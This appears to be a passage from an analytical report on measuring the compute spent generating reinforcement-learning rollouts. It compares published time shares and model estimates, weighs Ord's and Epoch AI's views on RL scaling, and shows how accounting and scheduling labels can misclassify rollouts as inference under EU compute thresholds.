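The memory limit explains how generation can be so inefficient. It restricts an H100 to about 0.3% of its peak arithmetic speed when the chip writes one answer at a time with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. Writing sixteen answers at once raises the maximum to about 5%, before allowing for the time spent reading their caches. The nearest measured figure is the 18.9% average in Gao and colleagues' test, but those chips were serving customers, not generating rollouts.

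A developer can calculate the utilization of its own run instead of assuming a value. *Transformer Math*, an explainer from the research group EleutherAI, sets training compute, 6PD, equal to the number of chips multiplied by the speed they achieve and the time they run. The same equation works for generation, with 2PT in place of 6PD. If eight chips with a combined peak of 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second run the 50-billion-weight model and generate 4,000 tokens per second in total, they perform 2 × (5 × 10^10) × 4,000 = 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is 5% of the peak.

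The "GPU utilisation" in Nvidia's standard monitoring tool is the share of time during which the chip was running any program, so a chip generating rollouts can show close to 100% even if it is mostly waiting for memory. Putting that number into the Commission's formula when the real utilisation is 5% would overstate the compute used for generation about twentyfold.

Measuring utilisation properly thus requires a token count, and a developer with one can calculate the FLOP without knowing anything about the chips. Epoch AI similarly prefers counting operations because estimates from hardware usually depend on an assumed utilisation. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulators, because it is simple, covers any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal the model's design. Their argument is strong for pre-training, where they put utilisation between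 20% and 60%. For rollouts, the plausible range of utilisation is so wide that token counts should be the main method, with chip time as a coarse check. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, a much bigger gap than the missing rollouts would cause in the example.

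## How large the share of rollouts has grown since 2024

Two percentages come up in discussions of rollout compute, and they are easy to confuse. One is the share of a reinforcement learning run that goes to generating rollouts, which is often above 70%. The other is the compute for all of reinforcement learning relative to the compute for pre-training. That was around 1% or less for most models until late 2024, and at least one developer now puts its post-training above 100%. To find out how much of a model's training compute went to rollouts, a developer has to combine the two:

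rollouts' share of training compute = g × r ÷ (1 + r)

Here g is the fraction of reinforcement learning FLOP used for generation, and r is the ratio of reinforcement learning FLOP to pre-training FLOP. The formula leaves out supervised fine-tuning.

Generation's share of reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning's share of total training compute both have to be measured in FLOP, but nearly all published values of the first are shares of time. Suppose reinforcement learning used 20% as many FLOP as pre-training, and the trainer used every rollout once. Generation is then 25% of the reinforcement learning FLOP and about 4% of the total. Replacing the 25% with a time share of 91% would raise the estimate to 15% of the total.

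### Measured shares of time

*History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance, reports the highest measurements. For models with 32 billion weights and a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, rollouts took 91% of training time for a maths model and 84% for a coding model. When the limit was 32,000 tokens or more, they took over 95%.

*RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports lower shares for a 14-billion-weight model trained on 32 H800 chips with the same software and 16,000-token limit. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of up to 70%, also for 16,000 tokens. It describes this as a share of training time in one place and of "computational resources" in another, which a reader could take to mean FLOP. Its charts come from an 8-billion-weight model with a 4,000-token limit, so it is unclear which model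 the 70% describes.

The lowest shares are the 49% and 58% that Gholipour and colleagues measured themselves. They trained a 32-billion-weight model on 16 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and averaged the share over the first 60 steps. For the 49% figure, their prompts and answers matched the lengths of real requests to a Microsoft Azure cluster in October 2024. For the 58% figure, they kept the prompts and made the answers longer to imitate extended reasoning.

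| Measurement | Weights | Limit per answer | Rollouts' share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, maths | 32 billion | 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| He and colleagues, code | 32 billion | 16,000 | 84% |
| He and colleagues, longer answers | Not given separately | 32,000 or more | Over 95% |
| Gao and colleagues, maths | 14 billion | 16,000 | 72% |
| Gao and colleagues, code | 14 billion | 16,000 | 66% |
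| Gao and colleagues, answers scored by a grader model | 14 billion | 16,000 | 71% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unclear | 16,000 | Up to 70% |
| Gholipour and colleagues, ordinary answers | 32 billion | Lengths from Azure requests | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues, longer answers | 32 billion | Azure lengths scaled up | 58% |

The figure of roughly 70% that Gholipour and colleagues collected from other research is the RollPacker measurement, so it shouldn't count twice.

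### Why the measurements differ so much

Most of the spread probably comes from answer length. In one of the maths runs that He and colleagues traced, on 64 GPUs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps. In the RollPacker tests, three quarters of the answers were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, even though the longest reached the 16,000-token limit. The limit is therefore a poor guide to answer length, and two papers that both report "16K" can describe very different workloads.

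Gholipour and colleagues' comparison is the cleanest evidence because they changed only the length of the answers. The rise from 49% to 58% is larger than it looks, since rollouts went from taking about as long as everything else combined to taking 1.4 times as long. Similarly, a rise from 91% to 95% means going from 10 times as long to 19 times. Longer answers also give the trainer more tokens to process, so generation time must be growing faster than training time.

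Rollouts can get longer during a run, so a token estimate based on the first few steps can be too low. If the average rollout length rose steadily from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the average over the whole run would be 5,500, more than five times the starting length.

The type of task has a smaller effect. Coding has a lower rollout share than maths in both studies that compare them. In the RollPacker tests, scoring took 5% of the time for maths and 13% for code, because the system has to run each program to test it. That difference alone is enough to explain the gap in rollout share.

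The effect of group size is harder to judge. He and colleagues usually generate 16 answers per prompt, while the RollPacker tests used 8. More answers make a batch more likely to contain one very long answer that everything else has to wait for. But more answers also give the trainer more work, and larger batches make generation more efficient. None of these studies varied group size alone, so the difference between 16 and 8 may explain little of the gap.

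All the timings describe synchronous training, in which GPUs that finish generating early wait for the others. He et al. found that the first GPU to finish its answers sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. For much of the "rollout time", then, many of the chips generate nothing. In an asynchronous system, generation and training overlap, so the rollouts' share of step time means little. The nearest equivalent is the split of chips between the two jobs.

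### Faster rollouts can use more FLOP

These papers all measure rollout time because their researchers want to reduce it, and some of their methods reduce time by doing extra arithmetic.

RollPacker starts more answers than it needs and keeps the ones that finish first. For a step that needs 128 prompts with 8 answers each (1,024 answers), it starts 160 prompts with 10 answers each (1,600 answers). It stops the rest and queues the prompts that produced long answers to run together in a later round that doesn't select answers by speed. On a coding task, five steps with this method took about two thirds as long as five ordinary steps. The European Commission's example of keeping 10 samples out of 100 suggests that a developer should count the compute used on the unfinished answers, since the system discarded them in order to select others.

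He and colleagues use the model's earlier answers to the same prompt as the guesses in speculative decoding. This works because the model changes slowly enough that 75% to 95% of the tokens are reusable from one pass through the prompts to the next. Their system ran up to 2.6 times as fast as existing ones, but the model still has to process the guesses it rejects.

A developer that adopts either method could report a falling share of time spent on rollouts while its rollout FLOP rise. The published time shares also show no trend from year to year. The newest measurements are the lowest because the answers in them were short.

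Longer answers also barely change the share of reinforcement learning compute used for generation. If the trainer uses every token once, generation is about a quarter of the FLOP whether the answers have 1,000 tokens or 30,000. The amount of filtering can change that share, but most of the growth in rollout compute since 2024 has to come from developers doing more reinforcement learning.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the 20% estimate

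Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Reinforcement learning accounted for only part of the post-training compute.

The best-known figure for an early reasoning model is an outside estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, puts R1's reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute. The estimate, originally by Ege Erdil, assumes about 2 trillion generated tokens. With 37 billion active weights, that comes to roughly 8 FLOP per active weight per token, 6 for the update and 2 for generation, so the estimate appears to include rollouts.

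The estimate is almost certainly too high. DeepSeek has disclosed that R1-Zero's run took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours. Even with an 8-bit peak of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, the same as an H100's, those chips would have had to average more than 80% of that peak to reach the estimate. Denain and Wu assume at most 20% for reinforcement learning. The figure of 2 trillion tokens is also implausible, because the run produced about 5.3 million answers, which would have had to average about 380,000 tokens each.

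If the answers averaged 6,000 tokens, as the previous section assumed, the R1-Zero run took about 0.4% of V3's pre-training compute. R1 went through more reinforcement learning than that, but the later stages would have to be far larger than the R1-Zero run to bring the total near 20%.

### From o1 to o3

OpenAI has never published how much reinforcement learning compute it used to train its reasoning models. The widely repeated claim that o3 used ten times as much as o1 comes from a chart in the o3 launch video, which plots scores on AIME, a difficult maths competition, against training compute. Epoch AI notes that the presenters didn't explain the chart beyond what it shows.

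The horizontal axis most likely shows reinforcement learning compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solves around 25% of the problems. If the axis showed total compute, including pre-training, a model with so little would solve almost none. The axis gives only relative amounts, so the chart shows a tenfold increase but not the amount it started from. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI counted the compute used to generate rollouts.

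Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning. He said $1 million was enough for large gains, and that companies were working to increase their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Epoch AI converts hundreds of millions of dollars to more than 10^26 FLOP. Amodei presumably knew Anthropic's figures and was guessing at those of other companies.

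### Two models with very little reinforcement learning

Some developers got good results with far less, and Epoch AI's estimates for two of them show how easily calculations can treat rollouts inconsistently.

Nvidia disclosed that the reasoning stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a model with 253 billion weights, took 140,000 H100-hours. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation, which is typical of pre-training, and got about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, under 1% of the pre-training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, the model Nvidia started from. Utilisation of 5% is more plausible for a run dominated by generation, and would give 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or less than 0.1%.

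For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI counted tokens instead. The run had 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 answers per problem. Epoch AI read a length of 10,000 tokens per answer off a graph, which gives 460 million tokens in total. Multiplying by 6 FLOP for each of the model's 14 billion weights gives about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.01% of pre-training compute. Including the compute used to generate the answers would raise this figure by a third. Leaving it out makes no difference here because the model is so far from any threshold, but it would on a larger run.

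Before reinforcement learning, Nvidia trained its model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. The two models' low shares are therefore weak evidence of what a developer needs to train the first model of its kind.

### Epoch AI's forecast and Grok 4

In the same article, Epoch AI forecast that if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with the largest training runs by 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year.

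The forecast started from a level near R1's estimated 6 × 10^23 FLOP, while the largest runs were above 10^26. If R1's true figure was closer to 10^22, the gap was about 50 times wider. At such a fast growth rate, that would delay the crossing by only five to nine months, so the forecast depends much more on the assumption of continued tenfold growth than on the starting point.

xAI seemed to get there early. In July 2025, its launch video for Grok 4 included a chart with one colour for pre-training compute and another for reinforcement learning. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford reproduces it in an analysis of reinforcement learning's returns. As Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads the chart, the two amounts were about equal, which would make r roughly 100%.

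A chart from a product launch is weak evidence for a compute figure, and the share depends on what the bars measure. If they show chip time, they could overstate reinforcement learning's share of FLOP. With pre-training at 30% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 13%, as in the previous section's example of 9,000 chips, equal chip time would mean less than half as many FLOP for reinforcement learning. If the bars show only the trainer's FLOP, they would understate the share because they leave out rollouts.

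### GPT-5 and a smaller denominator

The share can also rise because pre-training shrinks. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The comparison covers only the final training run, not the experiments behind it.

Epoch AI uses rough figures for GPT-4.5 of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. It estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. Pre-training would then cost $20 million, and post-training would rise from 1% of pre-training to 10% while still costing $2 million. The figures are illustrative, and Epoch AI gives no split for GPT-5 itself.

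Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. They don't show how they know this. If they are right, OpenAI's r rose with every increase in reinforcement learning, because the pre-training stayed the same.

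### What is known about 2026

Developers still differ widely in how much post-training they do. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that post-training for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, used about 5% as much compute as pre-training. They think Google was likely below 5% when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that it has since done more post-training for Gemini 3 but remains behind other large developers. They give no method for these figures either.

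Cursor says that it used more compute on post-training Composer 1.5 than on pre-training it. This is better evidence than any reading of a chart because it comes from the model's developer. However, the statement covers all of post-training and doesn't show how Cursor counted rollouts.

Open-weight developers often publish details of their reinforcement learning, but not enough to work out how many tokens a run generated. Kourabi and Patel note, for example, that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. At 16 answers of 10,000 tokens per task, one pass through these tasks would produce about 4 billion tokens. He et al. say that a complete run typically goes through its prompts 50 to 100 times, which would bring the total to 200 to 400 billion. An outsider would need to know the number of passes, the answers per task and their average length over the whole run, as well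 as the number of tasks.

As of early October, there appears to be no published outside estimate of the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning for closed frontier models released in 2026. The figures below therefore don't cover these models, although the split matters most for them.

| Model | Reinforcement learning compared with pre-training | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most models before September 2024 | About 1%, all post-training | Estimated by Epoch AI |
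| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% | Estimated by Epoch AI; hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | About 0.4% | Calculated from disclosed answers and weights, with an assumed length |
| OpenAI o3 | Ten times o1's amount; share unknown | Inferred from OpenAI's chart |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% | Estimated from disclosed chip-hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% | Estimated from disclosed steps and a graph of lengths |
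| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Likely under 5%, all post-training | Estimated by Kourabi and Patel, no method given |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | Inferred from xAI's chart |
| GPT-5 | No figure | Epoch AI infers only that post-training grew |
| Qwen, January 2026 | About 5%, all post-training | Estimated by Kourabi and Patel, no method given |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100%, all post-training | Disclosed by Cursor |

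The rows mix developers, definitions and levels of evidence, so they don't form a single trend. They do suggest that the upper end of the range has risen from around 1% to around 100% in less than two years.

### What this means for the total

When both quantities are in FLOP, the formula gives rollouts' share of the total. The second column below assumes that the trainer uses every rollout token once, and the third assumes that it uses one token in ten.

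| Reinforcement learning compared with pre-training | Rollouts' share, all tokens used | Rollouts' share, one in ten used |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2% | 7% |
| 100% | 13% | 38% |
| 1,000% | 23% | 70% |

In 2024, a developer that left rollouts out of its training compute would usually have underestimated the total by less than 1%, which is much smaller than the other uncertainties in a compute estimate. At the level xAI's chart suggests, the same mistake would omit an eighth of the total, or more than a third if the developer filtered its rollouts heavily. The last row is hypothetical, and whether any developer reaches that level depends on whether so much reinforcement learning is worth the money.

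### Ord's case that the growth will stop

Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute and has seemed to need little of it only because it started from almost nothing. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show accuracy on AIME, one as training compute for reinforcement learning increases and the other as the model gets more compute to answer each question. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100.

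Over that range, increasing inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while increasing reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added 30 percentage points for inference and about 16 for reinforcement learning. Because reinforcement learning needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute (two tenfold increases) takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute (four).

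Ord checks this against the o3 chart, where a 10,000-fold increase raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%, again close to 16 points per tenfold step. By his rule, ten times more reinforcement learning should be worth about three times more inference (roughly the square root of ten). He also compares finished models, and in OpenAI's charts o1 does need about three times as many tokens as o3 for the same score.

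Ord finds the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on two other benchmarks, and says it would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. But OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 used, so Ord has to infer the tenfold increase from his rule, which means the increase can't also confirm the rule.

Reinforcement learning compares even less favorably with pre-training. Ord cites two earlier studies that equate 100 times more training compute with about 1,000 times more inference. By his rule, an improvement like the one each new generation brought from GPT-1 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. This estimate combines two rough conversions and is much less certain than the 10,000 figure.

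Ord's argument about compute is simple arithmetic and holds up better. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute of pre-training. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times, and the one after that raises it about nine times. Ord concluded in November 2025 that there might be another jump or two, from 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning, before further growth required much more total compute.

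### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that when a model can already solve a task with enough thinking, more inference is often a better use of compute than more reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference, and a slope on one benchmark doesn't measure that.

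It also considers the data too thin to support the 10,000 figure. Ord read slopes from a few points on charts whose axes had no numbers. He has a partial answer, because OpenAI later released a version of the o1 charts with relative amounts marked, and they confirm the factor of 100. The small number of points remains a problem, as does the choice of benchmark. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so the line has to flatten eventually, and Ord himself thinks it is the middle of an S-curve.

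Epoch AI's strongest evidence is that the slope, meaning the improvement from each tenfold increase in compute, depends on the training method. In one study, a method called Scaled RL had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling the slope would remove the disadvantage Ord calculated for reinforcement learning, so 100 times more reinforcement learning would help as much as 100 times more inference. The study used much less compute than o1 or o3, and OpenAI may not have been using anything like GRPO. Still, Epoch AI reasonably argues that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it used such a small share of total compute.

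The rest of the reply is about the cost of using models. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given ability level falls five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Because GPT-5.2 costs more per token, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is close to fivefold a year. This weakens Ord's claim that long answers will stay expensive, but it has little bearing on how much compute developers will use for training.

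Epoch AI makes the stronger argument about the size of the number, and Ord makes the stronger one about the budget. Even if the slope were much steeper, a tenfold increase would be expensive once reinforcement learning is as large as pre-training. Epoch AI's own 2025 forecast also has growth slowing at that point.

Even if growth slowed, rollouts wouldn't return to being a small share of training compute. If reinforcement learning and pre-training compute stayed equal and both grew fourfold a year, rollouts would remain 13% to 38% of the total, and their FLOP would also grow fourfold a year. If a developer at Grok 4's apparent level of reinforcement learning made just the first of the jumps that Ord still thinks possible, without more pre-training, reinforcement learning would make up about 91% of its training compute.

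## How rollout compute can be recorded as inference

A developer that generates rollouts normally records the work at least three times. Its accountants record what the chips cost, its infrastructure staff record who used them, and its compliance staff estimate and declare how many FLOP went into each model. These records serve different purposes, so the same rollout can correctly appear as research in the accounts, inference in the chip allocation and training in the declaration. Errors arise when someone copies labels from the other two records into the declaration.

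### Three records of the same chips

Financial accounts record money spent over a period, such as a quarter. They divide spending by purpose, and rollouts could fall under either research and development or cost of revenue (what a company spends to deliver what it sells). Internally, companies count chips or chip-hours to share out scarce hardware, so they tend to divide the count by team, cluster or project. The figure for a regulator is in FLOP and covers a single model, even if its training spanned several accounting periods.

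Suppose a developer generates rollouts in December 2026 on chips borrowed overnight from the team that serves customers, and releases the resulting model in March 2027. The developer can correctly record the rollouts' cost, chip-hours and FLOP in different places. The cost belongs in research expense for 2026. The chip-hours may stay under the serving team's name, because that team reserved the hardware. The FLOP belong in the training compute of the model released in 2027.

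Research spending can also cover much more than training released models. It includes failed experiments, which the European Commission lets developers leave out of training compute, and sometimes staff use of a finished model. A mismatch between the records is therefore a reason to ask the developer to reconcile them, but weak evidence of concealment.

### Research expense or cost of revenue

In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board's Topic 730 requires companies to expense research and development costs as they incur them and to disclose the total for each period. Development includes designing a new product or significantly improving an existing one, but not making routine changes to one already on sale. Rollouts for an unreleased model easily fit this definition. Rollouts for a small weekly update might not, and a company could reasonably include their cost in cost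 of revenue. Separate rules on software can require a company to record some development costs as an asset instead.

Chips that a company owns and can use for several purposes are an asset too. The company spreads their cost over their useful life and records only the share for research use as research expense. For indirect costs, the rule requires a reasonable allocation but doesn't prescribe a formula. When the same chips serve customers by day and generate rollouts at night, the share counted as research depends on the company's own usage records.

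The choice affects gross margin, the share of revenue left after cost of revenue. Suppose a company has revenue of $1,000 million and spends $400 million on serving customers and $100 million on rollouts.

| | Rollouts as research expense | Rollouts as cost of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Cost of revenue | $400 million | $500 million |
| Gross margin | 60% | 50% |
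| Research expense for rollouts | $100 million | None |
| Left after both costs | $500 million | $500 million |

The company earns the same amount either way, but investors tend to prefer that it record rollouts as research, because a high gross margin suggests that more sales will eventually pay for the research. A company that wants to sell shares therefore has a financial reason to call rollouts research, but one close to a compute threshold has a regulatory reason to call them inference.

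The accounting incentive protects the declared figure only if the developer bases its declaration on its accounts. A developer could book rollouts as research for its investors and still leave them out of its training compute. It would then have to explain why work it described as developing a model had not contributed to that model. The incentive can also reverse, since a company that wanted to show falling research spending might book rollouts as cost of revenue instead and accept a lower margin.

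### What companies disclose about their compute

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed on 26 October for a share listing, contains the fullest public accounts from a developer that mainly builds frontier models. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and recorded $2.38 billion of that as cost of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The article estimates that free access to Claude took at most $0.64 billion, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

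Rollouts for new models presumably belong in that $5.93 billion, but so does the staff's everyday use of Claude, which is ordinary inference. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost. A reader can't work out the company's training compute from these figures, let alone its rollout compute.

The sums are large enough for the classification to matter to investors. Anthropic kept about 85% of its revenue after serving costs. If it had recorded another $1 billion of its research compute as cost of revenue, it would have kept about 79%. Its half-year operating loss would still have been $693 million, the figure given in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. The $1 billion is illustrative, not an estimate of Anthropic's spending on rollouts.

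Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic later added third-quarter results, which showed revenue of $17 billion and a return to an operating loss after a profitable second quarter. The research firm Sacra puts compute and infrastructure costs for that quarter at $9.863 billion. Revenue was 1.72 times that amount, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. Moving rollouts from one expense line to another does not change this ratio, because it includes all compute costs. For the same reason, the ratio does not establish a gross margin.

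Anthropic attributed the decline mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more per unit than capacity it books in advance. The higher price does not buy more computation per chip-hour, so even an exact split of Anthropic's spending between training and serving would not show how its FLOP were split.

SpaceX acquired the AI developer xAI in early 2026 and listed its shares in June. According to ChainCatcher's rendering of the prospectus, the company describes its infrastructure as supporting both the training and the inference of Grok, xAI's model. Elsewhere in the prospectus, SpaceX calls itself the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". These descriptions are compatible, but they show that one can tell little from a cluster's name about the work it does.

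OpenAI has filed only confidentially for a listing, which it has postponed until 2027. Its audited 2025 accounts reached the public through the press, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) treats them as reported rather than filed. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. About 81% of cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which is also OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. If one cloud company provides the chips for both rollouts and customer traffic, the supplier's name doesn't help separate the two.

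### How much research compute needs classifying

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed more useful figures when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, because both stated how much they had spent on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the companies' released models, then compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

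| Company and spending period | Research compute | Share for final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $109 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $189 million |

They matched each period's spending with models released about a quarter later, because companies pay for training before release. The last column covers small-scale experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. The Commission's cumulative measure for a released model can include some of that work, such as private synthetic data, but excludes other work, such as exploratory experiments.

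At OpenAI, the remainder was about nine times the cost of the final runs. If a ninth of it had gone to data and rollouts that helped the released models, classifying that share correctly would have doubled the cost attributed to those models. The comparison doesn't show that the real fraction was that high, only that the attributed cost depends heavily on how the remainder is divided, and companies report it as one sum.

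The shares are also rough. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for much of MiniMax's total, and excluding the Hailuo family would lower the company's share to about 12%. Z.ai's research figure leaves out the cost of hardware the company owns. Denain and Wu stress that they compare spending, not FLOP, and that research tends to use chips less efficiently than a final run.

Rollouts further complicate the conversion between cost and compute because they typically run at lower utilisation than pre-training. At $2 per chip-hour on an H800, 10^23 FLOP costs about $1.1 million at 5% utilisation and about $0.19 million at 30%. A company that generates many rollouts will therefore have a higher training cost than one that does the same amount of arithmetic in pre-training.

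### Labels by cluster

A company can label rollouts "inference" for several practical reasons, the simplest being where they run. If a data centre mostly serves customers, it is convenient to report all its chip-hours as inference. Asynchronous systems make this easy because the generator and the trainer can use separate clusters.

If the developer of the earlier 50-billion-weight model generated all its rollouts in a cluster it classed as inference, and declared only its training cluster's compute, it would report 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.08 × 10^25 and appear to be below the EU's threshold. If only half the rollouts ran there, it would report 1.02 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold.

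Network records would contradict the cluster's label by showing frequent weight updates coming in and scored answers going out.

Labelling by cluster can also overstate training compute. xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre for its own models and has since agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Counting the data centre as xAI's training compute would now include Anthropic's work, some of which may be serving customers.

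### Labels by software or job type

Large clusters use a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to chips and often tags each job with a type. An engineer may reasonably tag every vLLM job as inference, including reinforcement learning rollouts, because the tag helps the scheduler choose suitable chips and memory settings. This causes an undercount only if someone later measures training compute by adding up the jobs tagged "training".

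This mistake can also leave out the compute used by the grader and reference models, which DeepSeek's framework for R1 runs in a module called "inference". If the 50-billion-weight model had a grader and a reference model of its own size, and each made one pass over every rollout, the true total would be 1.32 × 10^25 FLOP. The jobs tagged "training" would still total only 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The true total would be about 38% higher, which is outside even the Commission's 30% margin.

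A job's settings are better evidence of its purpose than its tag is. A rollout job usually takes its prompts from a training set, generates several answers to each, and saves the results where the trainer can read them. The software's name can mislead in either direction. Apple adapted its own training software to generate rollouts, so counting jobs by software would classify Apple's generators as training.

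### Labels by team, and the use of idle serving chips

Companies often charge chip-hours to the team that reserved the chips. When the serving team lends hardware overnight for rollouts, the hours can stay on its account because moving them would take extra bookkeeping and wouldn't change the company's total bill.

Both teams may like this arrangement for reasons unrelated to regulation. Researchers get rollouts without using up their own quota, and the serving team's chips show higher utilization.

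A hypothetical company shows how much compute could be involved. It has 25,000 serving chips that customers don't need for 8 hours a day, and it uses them for rollouts over 30 days:

25,000 × 8 × 30 = 6 million chip-hours

At an H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 5% utilisation, that comes to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 11% of the EU's threshold, which is enough for the 50-billion-weight model to generate nearly 11 trillion tokens. If the company did the same every night, the rollouts alone would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over nine months. They would count towards one model's total only if they all contributed to that model.

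The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 1% it would be about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and at 20% about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

25,000 chips is not many for a large developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the example would use about 1.5% of it for a third of each day. It is less certain that large developers have idle serving chips. The low utilisation in Gao and colleagues' small test suggests they might, but Anthropic reports that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. Demand could still fall at night, though a company short of chips would have other uses for the spare hours, including customers' overnight jobs.

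The compute in this example would barely show in the financial accounts. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, 6 million chip-hours cost $9 million to $18 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's cost of revenue for half a year. An auditor checking whether the accounts were broadly accurate might never ask about that expense, although the compute could take a model over a legal threshold. The compute would appear in the scheduler's logs of which jobs ran on the lent chips, and in the logs of rollouts that stopped when customer traffic returned.

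Large companies with several business units have a similar problem on a bigger scale. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, and that half includes serving Gemini to businesses and renting chips to other companies. If Google's researchers generated rollouts on some of that capacity, a report by business unit would not separate the rollouts from either of those uses.

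### Labels by supplier invoice

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so the first record of a rollout's cost may be a cloud company's invoice. An invoice normally lists the type of chip, the location and the hours. The AI developer's finance department has to add the purpose, and may assign one purpose to a whole contract. If the developer rented the chips to meet customer demand, it records the contract as cost of revenue, including the cost of any rollouts later run on those chips.

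Some contracts make the invoice even less informative. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and its minimum commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion six months later. As long as usage stays below the minimum, the company pays the same amount whether a chip serves a customer, generates rollouts or does nothing. Rollouts on spare chips therefore cost almost nothing extra, apart from the value of any other use the company gives up.

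A developer can also overlook compute it buys from other developers. When it pays another company to grade rollouts with that company's model, the bill is for tokens, and its accountants may file it with software subscriptions. The grading counts as training compute under the better reading of the Commission's rules, but the buyer's chip records don't show it.

Estimates of a developer's total compute have a similar gap. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's compute figures presumably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models on Azure. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%. Excluding them doesn't lower training compute, because they mostly serve customers. But an outsider can't reliably estimate training compute by subtracting known customer traffic from a developer's total, because the two figures may cover different chips.

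How much the error changes a declaration depends on how many rollouts ran under the misfiled contract. The developer can correct it with the cloud account's detailed usage log, which can link hours to particular jobs. For outside graders, the developer can use the token counts on the bill.

### Labels by timing

After a release, a company has good reason to treat a model as a product and the compute used on it as an operating cost. Small updates may count as routine changes under the accounting rule, and the team that runs the product may also run the updates. Compliance staff may have closed the training file on the release date.

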